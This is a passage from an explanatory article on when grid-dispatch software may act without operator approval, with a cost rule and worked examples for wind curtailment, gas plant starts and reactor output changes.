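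Workload is another reason. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators in Texas may have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during Winter Storm Uri, or about 70 a minute, compared with a normal 1,000 a day. They based the estimate on the number of components in ERCOT's network, not on a count of alarms, but even a tenth as many would be too many to read. A working group on AI in network operation at CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, also considered data overload and the mental load on operators. Rules add to the workload, and NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages in 2023.

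Software also applies the same rule on every shift, which makes its behaviour easier to test. Corrections and errors both take effect everywhere at once. The benefit of this consistency may be modest for routine dispatch, because NESO found only a weak link between skipped offers and individual operators' discretion.

### The case for keeping approval

Under NERC's standards, the organisation that installed the software remains responsible whether or not an operator approved its instructions. The usual argument for requiring approval is that an operator can be held accountable, while a program can't lose its licence or answer to an inquiry. This is a good reason when there is time for a real check, but an operator with 13 seconds to check an instruction adds little beyond a name on the record. For actions too fast to check properly, the person who sets the software's limits should be accountable.

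Unusual events are a stronger reason to give operators the final say. A model has few examples of them, the digital twin may share its mistaken assumptions, and an operator who phones a plant may learn of a fault that isn't in any database. This conflicts with Kroposki's hope for more automation in emergencies, when operators most need help. The conflict is smaller if the automation consists of simple, tested responses, such as disconnecting some customers when the frequency falls too low. It remains for a new plan from a language model, even one that arrives just as quickly.

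### A wind reduction, a gas start and a reactor power change

A rough test is whether the errors that approval prevents cost more than the delay. Let $p$ be the chance that an instruction is wrong, $q$ the chance that an operator notices, $L$ the loss if nobody does, $c$ the cost of each minute's delay and $\tau$ the length of the delay in minutes. Leaving aside good instructions that the operator wrongly rejects, approval is worthwhile if

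$$p\,q\,L>c\,\tau$$

The probabilities below are illustrative, and the costs come from the three-block day.

| Mistaken action | Loss if nobody notices | Chance of error | Chance of noticing | Value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting 100 MW of wind for five minutes | about $420 of extra gas | 2% | 50% | about $4 |
| Starting a gas plant that isn't needed | $30,000 for the start alone | 5% | 50% | $750 |
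| Stopping a 900 MW reactor for 24 hours | $864,000 of extra gas | 1% | 50% | about $4,300 |

Cutting wind output is quick and, if the wind holds, easy to reverse. Waiting for approval could let an overloaded line disconnect, so the software can reasonably act alone within limits. Without limits, a false signal could cut all 800 MW of wind at once, which would be like losing a large power station. The system operator could cap how much wind output the software can cut without approval and make each instruction expire after 15 minutes.

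A cold combined-cycle gas plant takes hours to start, so a ten-minute check makes very little difference if the recommendation arrives early. The operator can ask the plant's staff whether they have bought the gas and whether the last start succeeded. The software should therefore recommend the start and wait for the operator's approval. But a simple-cycle turbine may have to replace a failed power station within minutes, so operators could approve its start in advance, for specified emergencies, and keep a way to cancel it.

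For a reactor, the limits on who may act matter more than the money. The scheduler can recommend a lower output and the system operator can request it, but the reactor operator must check the request against the state of the core, the planned tests and the time the reactor would need to return to higher output. Even a reduction to minimum output takes less than half an hour, so a request made an hour ahead leaves time for that check. Small changes within an agreed range can be automatic where the plant's design and licence allow it. A shutdown should never be automatic unless the plant's own protection system triggers it.
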